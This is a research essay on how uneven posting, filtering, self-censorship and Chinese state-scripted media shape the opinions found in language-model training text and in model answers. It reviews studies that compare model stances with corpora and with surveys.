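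Oswald, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *The Tip of the Iceberg*, describe the general pattern seen on Twitter as a consistent finding across platforms, periods and cultures. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, report that 3.1% of active Reddit accounts posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months, and that those accounts wrote a third of all content. That is about 16 times as much per account as everyone else wrote. Part of this gap arises because a person who writes thousands of comments has more chances to write a toxic one. The 3.1% figure depends on a strict definition of toxicity. Under the loosest definition Lee and colleagues tried, a third of accounts had posted at least one toxic comment.

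Lee and colleagues asked Americans to guess these figures. In their first study, participants thought on average that 38% of accounts had posted severely toxic comments and that these accounts wrote 38% of the content. The first guess was about 12 times the true figure, and the second was close to correct. People seem to have had a fair sense of how much these accounts wrote but to have ignored *d* in the formula, assuming that everyone wrote about the same amount.

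Van Bavel told Yang, Young and Vela of PBS in 2024 that people with extreme beliefs post by far the most, partly because they care more and partly because they want to persuade others. For the field experiment in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) recruited 520 Americans through Reddit adverts and invited them to discuss 20 political issues in six private forums over four weeks. Only 331 wrote anything. People who found the discussions toxic or disrespectful were more likely to stay silent, but among those who wrote, people who found the discussions toxic wrote more. An unpleasant discussion may therefore also drive some people away and provoke others to keep arguing.

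The writers who felt further from the group's views also wrote more, contrary to what a simple spiral of silence would predict. These were small private forums whose members mostly agreed, so disagreement may have felt safer there than on a public site. Offering people $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment spread participation more evenly, while reminders to be civil did not.

The bias toward strong opinions seems fairly stable, but the party that benefits from it can change. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) combined Americans' reported votes with how often they said they posted about politics. In 2020, Democratic voters' estimated share of posts on Twitter was about 45 percentage points higher than Republican voters' share. By 2024, after Twitter had become X, Republicans had a small lead. The national popular vote moved by only about six points between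 those elections. X's users still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024, but Democrats had become much less likely to post.

These estimates come from people's own reports of their posting, and they show who posted rather than what they wrote. Still, a corpus built from Twitter in 2020 would probably lean the opposite way from one built from X in 2024. Reddit's users leaned Democratic in both years. The direction of bias therefore depends on the platform and the date. The direction of social pressure also varies. Morales and Samahita found pressure toward liberal answers, while Russian law punishes people who criticise the government's war.

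Organisations can also produce large volumes of text. A government that scripts the news can have many outlets print the same article, which adds documents without adding anyone's opinion.

### What developers keep

A pretraining corpus contains only some of what people publish and few of their private messages. Developers also filter the text they collect. They now disclose little about the training data of leading models, so the best-documented examples are older.

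To train GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and kept those whose links had a score of at least three from other users' votes. For GPT-3, a year later, it trained a classifier to recognise text resembling those pages, books and Wikipedia, and used it to filter a much larger crawl of the web. The preferences of people who post and vote on Reddit therefore influenced whose writing the models learned from, including that of people who had never used the site.

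*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) tested a reconstruction of the GPT-3 filter on articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, were more likely to pass. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a widely used corpus whose creators had removed every page containing a word from a banned list. This filtering disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

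These results concern where writers live and whom they write about, so we can't infer from them which political opinions a filter favours. But any difference in the share of each side's documents that a filter keeps would multiply the odds in the formula once more. If a filter kept 60% of the documents for A in the invented town and 30% of those for B, A's share would rise from 15% to 27%, which would accidentally bring the corpus closer to private opinion. If the percentages were reversed, A's share would fall to 8%.

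Developers also remove duplicates, which reduces the weight of copied slogans and press releases but does little about a person who makes the same argument in fifty different ways.

### When people watch each other

The number of people willing to write something also depends on how many others have already written it. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, each person joins in once enough others have. Suppose ten colleagues all privately oppose a new office rule. The first will criticise it on the staff message board whatever the others do. The second will criticise it once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first post prompts the second, which prompts the third, until all ten have criticised the rule.

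Now suppose the second colleague waits for two other people to post instead of one. The first colleague posts and nobody follows. The message board contains one critic instead of ten, although all ten people still oppose the rule and nine of them are as cautious as before.

Real people are less consistent than the ones in the example, so the outcome may be less fragile than it looks. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make cascades less sensitive to such details. If any of the nine silent colleagues posts on impulse, the board has two critics, which is enough to restart the chain.

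In Kuran's 1989 model, people who have not yet joined the opposition praise the government rather than keep quiet, so a cascade could replace almost unanimous praise with almost unanimous criticism. Kuran cites a CIA study that judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before he fled the country. Ayatollah Khomeini, the opposition leader, publicly predicted the Shah's fall, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argued that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist rule had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

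These cases fit the theory, but surprise alone does not prove it. Nobody had a reliable measure of private opinion in Iran in 1977, so some people may have turned against the Shah later rather than hidden their opposition all along.

Morales and Samahita tested whether people become more willing to publish their opinions when they learn that others have agreed to publish theirs. They told some participants that most people in an earlier group (60% or 67%, depending on the statement) had agreed, and told others that few had (13% or 7%). Those who heard the high figure were about five points more willing to publish, even though they did not know what the earlier participants had said. The effect was weaker, and no longer statistically clear, among people who had read about "cancel culture". Five points is a modest response to such a large difference in how many others had agreed, so cascades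 on these topics would probably be slower and less complete than the one in the office.

In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) tested whether an election result can have a similar effect. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. They told half of them that Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016, and the other half that Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city. Both statements were true. They then quoted the wish of the founder of a group that campaigns for much less immigration for a lasting European-American majority, and offered participants a dollar to authorise a donation to the group.

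Some participants learned that the researchers would publish only overall percentages. Others learned that individual decisions would appear on a website for participants from the area, with a hint that their names might appear too. The table shows the share who authorised the donation.

| What participants learned | Private decision | Public decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
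| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

The news about Trump had almost no effect on the private donation rate, but it raised the public rate by 13 percentage points. Participants who heard it also thought anti-immigration views were more popular locally, and the stigma disappeared. Some participants may have wanted only the dollar, so the donation rates do not measure how many people held anti-immigration views. This does not affect the comparison between private and public decisions, because the dollar was available in both.

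Bursztyn and colleagues ran an earlier version around the 2016 election, in eight states where Trump was certain to win. Before the vote, 54% authorised the donation privately, compared with 34% of those who thought a researcher might contact them about their answers. In the week after, the figures were 49% and 48%. The groups were small and the rise from 34% to 48% falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it matches the Pittsburgh result. Neither experiment asked people to write anything, so neither shows directly that anti-immigration writing increased.

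### What text alone cannot show

Suppose a researcher downloads everything people wrote in the invented town, with usernames. She can see that 60 people wrote one document each in favour of A and 110 people wrote three each in favour of B. She can undo the effect of volume by counting each writer once, which changes A's share from 15% of documents to 35% of writers.

She cannot infer from the 35% of writers who support A that 60% of the town privately holds it. Suppose a second town of 1,000 adults has 353 people who privately hold A and 647 who hold B. Everyone there is sincere, and 17% of each group write, so this town also has 60 people writing for A and 110 writing for B. If they write as much as their counterparts in the first town, the two archives could be identical, even though A would win a secret ballot by 60% to 40% in the first town and lose by 35% to 65% in the second. Text alone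 therefore cannot identify private opinion. Without usernames, she could not even correct for volume.

To detect insincere writing by its style, perhaps by its use of stock phrases, a researcher would first need a group of writers whose private views she knew from some other source. This method would not help with people who wrote nothing. Websites have some information about silent readers, such as view counts, and *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) mentions these as something platforms could show their users. But view counts don't show whether readers agreed with a post. Even without social pressure, people write more about what is unusual than about what they take for granted, a tendency called reporting bias.

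Outside information about the pressure does help. In a second experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues asked about 1,800 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had authorised the anti-immigration donation. They gave him similar amounts whether he had donated privately or had donated publicly in an area that Clinton won, but more when he had donated publicly in an area that Trump won. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the Democrats saw a public donation in a Trump area as weaker evidence of his real views, because he might have been trying to please his neighbours. The donation was the same in every case, so participants could make this allowance only because they knew who had won locally and whether the donation was public.

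Some text in a corpus is closer to private opinion than the rest. People on anonymous forums have less to fear from employers and neighbours, and Lee and colleagues note that anonymity makes it easier to express socially undesirable views. But anonymous writers still have an audience. In the Reddit experiment, Oswald and colleagues found that people whose comments received upvotes went on to comment more, which could favour whatever opinion is popular in a forum. Anonymity also doesn't prevent a few accounts from producing much of the text, as they do on Reddit, where people usually write under pseudonyms.

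Memoirs may reveal opinions that their writers once kept to themselves, but the writers still have reputations to protect. People who join a growing opposition movement later portray themselves as long-standing members, according to *The Soviet Union's flag came down for the last time today 1991* (Utopia, You Are Standing In It), which summarizes Kuran's 1991 article. Memoirs written after a revolution may therefore exaggerate how many people had opposed the old government all along.

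Published polls and vote counts avoid the problem of volume because they count people instead of documents. Polls still measure survey opinion, which list experiments show can differ from private opinion. A secret ballot comes closer to private opinion. In a 2009 referendum, 57.5% of Swiss voters supported a ban on new minarets. That result covers only people who voted, on one question on one day, but a sentence reporting it is better evidence of what Swiss voters privately wanted than thousands of posts about minarets. Yet in a count of documents for and against the ban, that sentence would add at most one.

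## State-controlled media in training data

A government can change the balance of opinions in a text corpus by adding its own text and removing other people's. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traces this process from Chinese official scripts into training data and then into the answers of commercial chatbots. It is the fullest attempt so far to connect pressure on expression with model output. Five of its six studies focus on China, and the other compares 37 countries. The studies compare texts with other texts, or a model's answers with other answers, but none makes comparisons with survey opinion or private opinion.

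### Official wording on ordinary websites

China's central government has newspapers print articles written by officials. Waight and colleagues used 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and called the whole collection "state-coordinated media".

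They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from a huge archive of web pages called Common Crawl. For each pair of documents, they compared the sequences of five consecutive words using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²).

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times sequence i appears in each document. The result is 0 if the documents share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same ones in the same proportions. Waight and colleagues treated 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Of the pairs just above the cut-off, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying and the other judged that 95% did.

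Of the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched. The rate was about the same for documents that mentioned football or the weather. For documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, it ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from websites that Waight and colleagues had listed as government or news sites, so a developer who removed every site on the list would keep almost nine-tenths of the matches. The ten web domains with the most matches included a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matching pages shared only passages with the official articles, and the researchers think that standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet probably account for more matches than direct reprinting does. A match also doesn't show that the publisher believes the text. A company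 that copies a sentence about Xi Jinping onto its website may agree with it, want to look loyal or just need something to fill the page.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that state-produced news is 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia in the CulturaX training data. For that ratio, the researchers identified state news by matching text but Wikipedia pages by web address. CulturaX's creators had removed duplicates, which could have eliminated Wikipedia pages that other sites had copied. When the researchers matched text for both, the ratio was about 12.

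OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised official phrases. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 sequences of 20 words characteristic of state-coordinated media and 1,000 characteristic of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending, counting near copies as matches. Five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, at least as high as their rate for the ordinary ones.

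These percentages do not show how much state media the models had trained on, because the researchers chose phrases that a model was likely to memorise. Models can also easily learn stock phrases from other sources. For example, one model completed a phrase used in announcements about corrupt officials, which says that they kept breaking the rules even after the party's 18th congress. But models also reproduced some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles, which is better evidence that they had trained on the articles themselves.

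### Training a model on scripted news

For the third study, Waight and colleagues changed the training data themselves. They further pretrained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text, on different Chinese documents. One copy received scripted news. Another received unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripts by broad topic, year and length. A third received ordinary web text from CulturaX, without any pages that resembled state-coordinated media. The researchers then gave all the copies the same post-training, mostly in English, so that the models could answer questions.

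The researchers asked the model 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a copy of the model without the extra pretraining. After extra pretraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Unscripted news and ordinary web text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

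When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 examples of ordinary web text both answered yes. The copy trained on the same amount of scripted news answered that China is a democracy. The copy trained on unscripted news answered that China was not an autocracy but described its system as a hybrid.

The 80% is a share of comparisons, so it could come from many small improvements or a few large ones. When GPT-4o instead rated each answer on its own, scripted news still had the largest effect. However, the articles were matched only by broad topics such as "local politics", so some of the difference between scripted and unscripted news may come from what the articles were about.

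Of the six studies, only this one can show that scripted text caused a change in a model's answers. It probably overstates how much such text affects commercial models. The model was trained on the scripted articles immediately before post-training, and Good Authority warns that recently added documents tend to have more influence. The model also had little other Chinese text to dilute them. When Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect shrank, which suggests that post-training can offset some of what a model learns from scripts. They repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions.

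### Asking in two languages

The extra pretraining affected answers in Chinese more than answers in English. If commercial models had learned from Chinese state media, they should therefore describe China more favourably when people ask in Chinese. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China, each asked in Chinese and in English. They read both answers in the same language, so they could not tell which had been translated. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 75% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 53%, close to chance.

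Waight and colleagues extended the test to 828 questions about six countries, using language models as judges. The answer to the question asked in Chinese was more favourable to China in 69% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude 3 Opus. Larger models from the same company had larger gaps. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese. A check against human labels produced similar estimates, so errors by the judges probably do not explain the results.

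The fifth study used real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 came from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap between the languages appeared again. In a separate sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, nearly half of the users wanted ChatGPT to write something for them, such as a school essay or a work document. Some of that writing may end up online and in the training data of later models.

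For their sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, because local media probably supply much of the text in such languages. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, such as Vietnam and Turkmenistan, answers tended to be more favourable to the country in the national language than in English. In countries with the most press freedom, such as Norway and Estonia, the two Claude models' answers differed little between languages, while the GPT models' answers tended to be less favourable in the national language.

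### Other explanations

Waight and colleagues write that no single piece of their evidence is decisive, because each has other possible explanations. The matches show that official wording is in public training data, but not that it affects models. The pretraining experiment shows that it can change a small model, under conditions that may not resemble commercial training. The audits show that commercial models behave as if they had learned from state media, but not why. The researchers argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any alternative.

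Sincere approval seems the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. People who write in Chinese may on average like China's government more than people who write about it in English, and a model would reproduce that difference even if nobody had scripted or censored anything. The pretraining experiment provides some evidence against this explanation, because scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text. But ordinary Chinese web text also made answers more favourable, and some of the gap in commercial models may come from such text.

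The audits compare answers in two languages, so unusually critical English text would produce the same gap as unusually favourable Chinese text. In the comparison of countries, Waight and colleagues addressed this by replacing English with Spanish and then with Chinese. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese as the comparison. When they also asked about the United States and China in each national language, the relationship with press freedom largely disappeared, so it is unlikely that some languages produce more favourable answers about every country.

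Countries with little press freedom also differ from Norway in many other ways, including how much text their citizens put online. There are only 37 of them in total, and asking more questions about each does not increase that number. Developers may also do less post-training in some languages, which could leave more of the original training data's slant in the answers. A smaller study of national vaccination schedules suggests that health authorities' published guidance affects models' answers in a similar way. An institution may have this effect without censoring anyone if it publishes a lot of consistent text in a language with few other sources.

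I would put most weight on the pretraining experiment and the comparison of countries taken together.

The experiment shows that scripts can change a model's answers, and the comparison finds the expected pattern well beyond China. Neither measures how much of a commercial model's slant comes from state media, because only the companies can retrain those models without it.

### Newer models

Most of the models in the paper were obsolete by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated the memorisation test and the audits on newer ones. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

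DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, had a fairly small gap between languages, with the Chinese answer winning 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. *Cross-Model Audit* describes a second test that compares different models in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, at about 40 times the odds of the average model. A small gap between languages can therefore mean that a model has little slant or that it has the same slant in both. The second test also shows that slant depends on the developer as well as the language.

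In the paper, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. In the rerun, the researchers instead dropped any question that a model refused in either language, which removed 24% of questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If those were the most sensitive questions, the gap measured on the rest may be inaccurate.

*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the official phrases, and still complete them more often than ordinary web phrases. The rise over time is hard to interpret because the test also changed. The researchers explicitly told the newer models to continue the text without comment, and let them write up to four times as much. They also now look for the expected ending anywhere in the reply, so longer replies have more chances to match. These changes should matter less when comparing official and ordinary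 phrases within one model.

*Cross-National Audit* again finds more favourable answers in the national language where the press is less free. Refusals varied widely here too, from 2.5% of questions for GPT-5.5 to 34% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers could not repeat the pretraining experiment on commercial models, so the reruns show that the pattern has persisted but not what causes it.

### What citizens privately think

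A favourable description of a government does not show how many people support it. A model's answers in Chinese could be closer to the private opinions of Chinese citizens than its answers in English, or further from them. Waight and colleagues did not test this, and doing so would require some measure of private opinion in China.

List experiments find less support for the Chinese Communist Party than direct questions do. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found that more than 90% of respondents supported the party when asked directly, while list experiments put support between 50% and 70%. They regard this as an upper limit because some people may not trust the list to protect them. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*, used four list experiments in an online survey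 in China and found gaps of 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points between the two methods. On these figures, a corpus full of praise for the party would greatly overstate its support but might still correctly indicate that most people support it.

Research on Vladimir Putin's popularity gives a reason to doubt that such gaps are large. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) ran list experiments in early 2015 for *Is Putin's popularity real?* According to their memo for PONARS Eurasia, 86% of respondents in January and 88% in March supported Putin when asked directly, while the list estimates ranged from 79% to 81%.

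To check the method, the researchers ran the same kind of list experiment on Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, whom Russians should have no reason to lie about. The list estimate was still nine points below the 60% who said directly that they supported him, as the researchers explain in a later PONARS Eurasia memo. They call this artificial deflation. People seem to undercount when a list is longer, regardless of whose name is added.

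The right correction depends on why the list estimates are too low. If every estimate is nine points too low, Putin's support in 2015 was 88% to 90%, about what the polls found. If some people give the same number whichever list they see, the shortfall should be proportional to support. The list method missed 15% of Castro's support, and correcting Putin's estimate by the same proportion would raise it to between 93% and 95%. That is well above the polls and hard to believe, so a correction that works for one name may be wrong for another.

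The follow-up, *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, by Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues, used list experiments from late 2020 to mid-2022. At face value, the results made Putin 10 to 20 points less popular than polls suggested, but the placebo tests again pointed to artificial deflation, and more of it than before. The Russian news outlet IStories (2024) puts the deflation at about 22% for Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, and 12% for Pavel Grudinin, who came second in the 2018 presidential election. It objects that Grudinin was a poor placebo because people may have been afraid to tell pollsters that they supported him, in which case the direct figure would be too low and the true deflation would be more than 12%. It also notes that the researchers did not explain why deflation had grown since 2015.

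If list experiments deflated support in China as much as they deflated support for Castro in the later Russian surveys, roughly 20 points of the Chinese gaps could be artificial. That would leave a gap of about 5 points in Robinson and Tannenberg's results and between almost nothing and about 20 points in those of Carter and colleagues. The same doubt applies to the ten-point gap in Russian support for the war. But deflation does not prove that people answer pollsters honestly. Fear and undercounting both widen the gap between direct answers and list estimates, and a placebo can separate them only if people treat the placebo name like the sensitive one.

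### Scripts, deletions and caution

Officials can add text, censors can remove it, and citizens can decide not to write it. All three make a corpus look more favourable to the government, but they call for different corrections. Suppose 600 people in a country approve of the government and 400 disapprove, and each would write one page if free to. If half of the critics keep quiet, 75% of the pages are favourable. If censors then delete half of the critical pages, the share rises to 86%. If officials then post 300 copies of a favourable script on various websites, the share reaches 90%. A developer who removed every copy would only bring the share back to 86%, though 60% of people privately approve.

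Scripted text is the easiest of the three to study because it still exists. Waight and colleagues measured it directly in the matching study, though they say they captured only part of the state's intervention. State outlets tend to leave their articles free to read, while many independent newspapers use paywalls or sue AI companies to keep their articles out of training data. This would raise the state's share of a corpus even in countries where nobody deletes anything.

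Deleted text is harder to measure, since a researcher would need a copy from before the deletion. None of the six studies estimates how much critical writing is missing from CulturaX. The web text in the pretraining experiment had no close matches to official articles, but censors and cautious writers had already shaped it. The text's effect on the model's answers could reflect deletion, caution, sincere approval or a mixture.

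The comparison of countries cannot separate these effects either. Waight and colleagues repeated it with other measures of media freedom, including how often governments block political content online and an index of free expression that covers censorship, harassment of journalists and media self-censorship. The results were similar, as one would expect if governments that do one of these things usually do the others.

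When citizens are too cautious to write down an opinion, they leave no text for researchers to match to state media or recover after censorship. List experiments offer some evidence of this self-censorship, but they measure what people hide from a pollster, which may differ from what they avoid writing.

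## Whether models repeat the balance of text or infer past it

One hypothesis is that a model's answers follow the proportions of stances in its training text, whatever people privately think. A second is that the model learns who writes what and where, and uses this, together with polls, votes and candid accounts, to correct for one-sided text and estimate the views most people leave unsaid.

In the first invented town, 60% of adults privately held A, but only 15% of documents supported it. On the first hypothesis, a model trained on the town's archive would put support for A near 15%. On the second, it could come closer to 60% if other text helped it correct for the difference. Suppose the corpus also covered hundreds of towns that held secret ballots, and the odds of the less respectable view were typically eight times as high in the ballots as in the documents. The odds of A in the archive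 are 60 to 330, or 0.18, and multiplying by eight gives 1.45, or 59% support.

The same correction would fail in the second invented town, which had an identical archive but no insincere writers. It would again give 59%, although only 35% of that town held A. To treat the towns differently, a model would need evidence about the pressure in each, such as reports of people losing their jobs for supporting A.

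Both hypotheses could be right, but for different kinds of output. A model might repeat the balance of opinion in its training text when it continues an ordinary post about A, and infer private opinion when it completes a sentence about the result of a secret ballot. Most research so far has asked models for their own opinions, which tests the first hypothesis much better than the second.

### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

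Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models' stated opinions with both the text in training corpora and the answers of survey respondents. They used 32 questions about US Supreme Court cases on topics such as abortion, voting rights and gun control. Each question asked respondents which of two positions they preferred, and between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had answered each one in earlier surveys. For example, 54% of respondents (77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats) agreed with the Court that states could not ban large religious gatherings during the Covid pandemic.

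The researchers put the same questions to eight models: GPT-4o, Google's Gemma, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, two versions of OLMo (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI), T0 and BLOOMZ. They asked each question in three formats, with the options in both orders, and collected five answers to each version. A model's score for a case was the share of its 30 answers that supported the Court's decision.

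To score the text, Xu and colleagues searched five public corpora for keywords, including the names of the parties in each case. In Dolma, the corpus used to train OLMo, they collected between 57 and 2,005 documents per case, leaving out those too long for the scoring model. Llama 3 70B then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the decision) to 5 (strongly in favour), and they used the average as the corpus's score. On a small sample, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's. The correlation between two human annotators was 0.76 on 20 documents.

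The text and the survey answers sometimes favored opposite sides. When asked about lethal injection, 79% of respondents agreed with the Court that it was constitutional, and so did 71% of Democrats. The documents in Dolma had an average score of 2.25, which is on the side of neutral that opposes lethal injection. Opponents of the death penalty may write about lethal injection more than supporters do, or the scoring model may have counted news of botched executions as opposition.

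Across the 32 cases, both OLMo versions tended to support the Court more often where the documents in Dolma did, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.57. The models' answers generally had no significant correlation with the survey answers of Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole.

A correlation of 0.63 means that the documents' scores account for about 40% of the variation in the model's scores. With only 32 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.80, and a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant. The study could therefore have missed a modest relationship between models and respondents.

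### Comparing two correlations

One correlation can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them is due to chance. Xu and colleagues therefore used the Williams test, which takes into account that both correlations involve the same model's answers. Let *a* be the correlation between model and corpus, *b* the correlation between model and respondents, *c* the correlation between corpus and respondents, and *n* the number of questions. In its usual form, the test statistic is

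t = (a − b) · √[(n − 1)(1 + c)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (a + b)²(1 − c)³/4],

where K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc. Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 0.1. A model that correlates with its corpus at 0.63 would then need a correlation of about 0.2 or less with respondents for the difference to be significant.

GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo were significantly closer to Dolma and two similar corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR, than to the groups of respondents. Llama 3 70B correlated with RedPajama at 0.53 and with Democratic respondents at 0.48, but the difference was not statistically significant. T0 correlated significantly only with the surveyed public, but it was not significantly closer to the public than to any of the corpora. BLOOMZ, which was trained on text in many languages, had no significant correlation with Dolma, RedPajama or OSCAR.

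Only the OLMo models were trained on the exact corpus used in the comparison. For the others, the researchers used public corpora that may differ from their actual training data. Yet GPT-4o's answers also correlated with Dolma. Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR have similar slants, so a model trained on almost any large collection of English web text might match all three. The results fit the first hypothesis, but they can't show that a model follows its own corpus in particular.

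Llama 3 70B judged the documents and was also one of the eight models tested. If its scoring errors reflected its own opinions, and other models shared those opinions, the correlations would be too high. Some of its scores are also hard to believe. Documents on whether a state prosecutor could obtain Donald Trump's tax records averaged 1.5, which would mean strong opposition to the Court's decision to allow it. The model may have scored hostility to Trump as hostility to the ruling. Random mistakes of this kind would make the correlations too low.

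The corpus scores are based on counts of documents, so they reflect all the effects of silence, feigning and volume described earlier, and they include news reports whose writers expressed no opinion. The model was also asked for its own opinion, not its estimate of the public's, so the weak match with survey respondents is not evidence against the second hypothesis.

### Newer comparisons with training data

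Earlier researchers had mostly studied the problem by changing the training data. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, trained existing models further on political text and examined how their leanings changed. The scripted-news experiment also used this approach. This approach can establish cause and effect but, as Xu and colleagues point out, it does not examine what models learned in their original pretraining.

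In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied the data used to train OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models chosen because their training corpora did not overlap. Language models classified between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Another model labelled documents as supporting or opposing eight kinds of policy, such as more environmental protection or tighter limits on migration.

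The researchers then asked the three models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, collecting up to 2,160 answers to each. The table's last column gives the correlation, across the eight policies, between the stances in each dataset and those of the model at that stage of training.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
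| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.1% | 1.9% | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.1% | 1.4% | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.5% | 1.8% | 0.66 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3 post-training | 2.3% | 0.4% | 0.96 |
| Preferred answers | OLMo 3 post-training | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and by far the most in the post-training data. But OLMo 3 already leaned left before post-training. The correlation was statistically significant for every model except Pythia, perhaps because Pythia gave so many invalid answers.

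These correlations are higher than those for the Supreme Court cases, but each is based on only eight points, and the interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The four pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, even though they did not share documents, so Falcon 2's answers would probably match Dolma 3 about as well as they match RefinedWeb.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the proportions are the same. If documents supported three policies by margins of 10, 20 and 30 points and a model supported them by 30, 60 and 90, the correlation would be perfect even though the model had tripled every margin. Ceron and colleagues also warn that their results do not establish what would happen if developers changed the data. They did not compare the documents or the models with survey answers, let alone private opinion, so the two-to-one ratios do not show that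 the left is over-represented relative to the public.

### Asking about other people

Popularity offers a different test, because a model has to estimate something about other people. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products occurred in the training data of OLMo 3, and collected Wikipedia page views for each one. People usually look things up in private, so page views should be less affected by social pressure than writing is, though they measure interest and not approval.

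When the researchers asked which of two names was more popular, the smaller OLMo model's rankings correlated with the corpus counts at 0.74 and the larger model's at 0.80. Page views correlated with the corpus counts at 0.76.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow the corpus more closely than they follow real popularity. But they do not report a direct correlation between the models' judgments and page views, which they would need to show this. Page views and corpus counts are so closely related that a model that follows one will tend to follow the other.

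The rarest names give somewhat better evidence, because their page views and corpus counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.10. The two models' rankings correlated more strongly with corpus counts, at 0.28 and 0.31, though neither followed them closely. This supports a weak form of the first hypothesis, in which the amount of text about something influences a model's estimate of how popular it is.

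### What people do not bother to write

Evidence for the second hypothesis comes mostly from subjects that nobody has a reason to lie about. Text distorts these too, because of reporting bias. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) illustrates this with counts from about a trillion words of web text, in which "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "hugged" 610,000 times and "exhaled" 169,000 times. The text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, though the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

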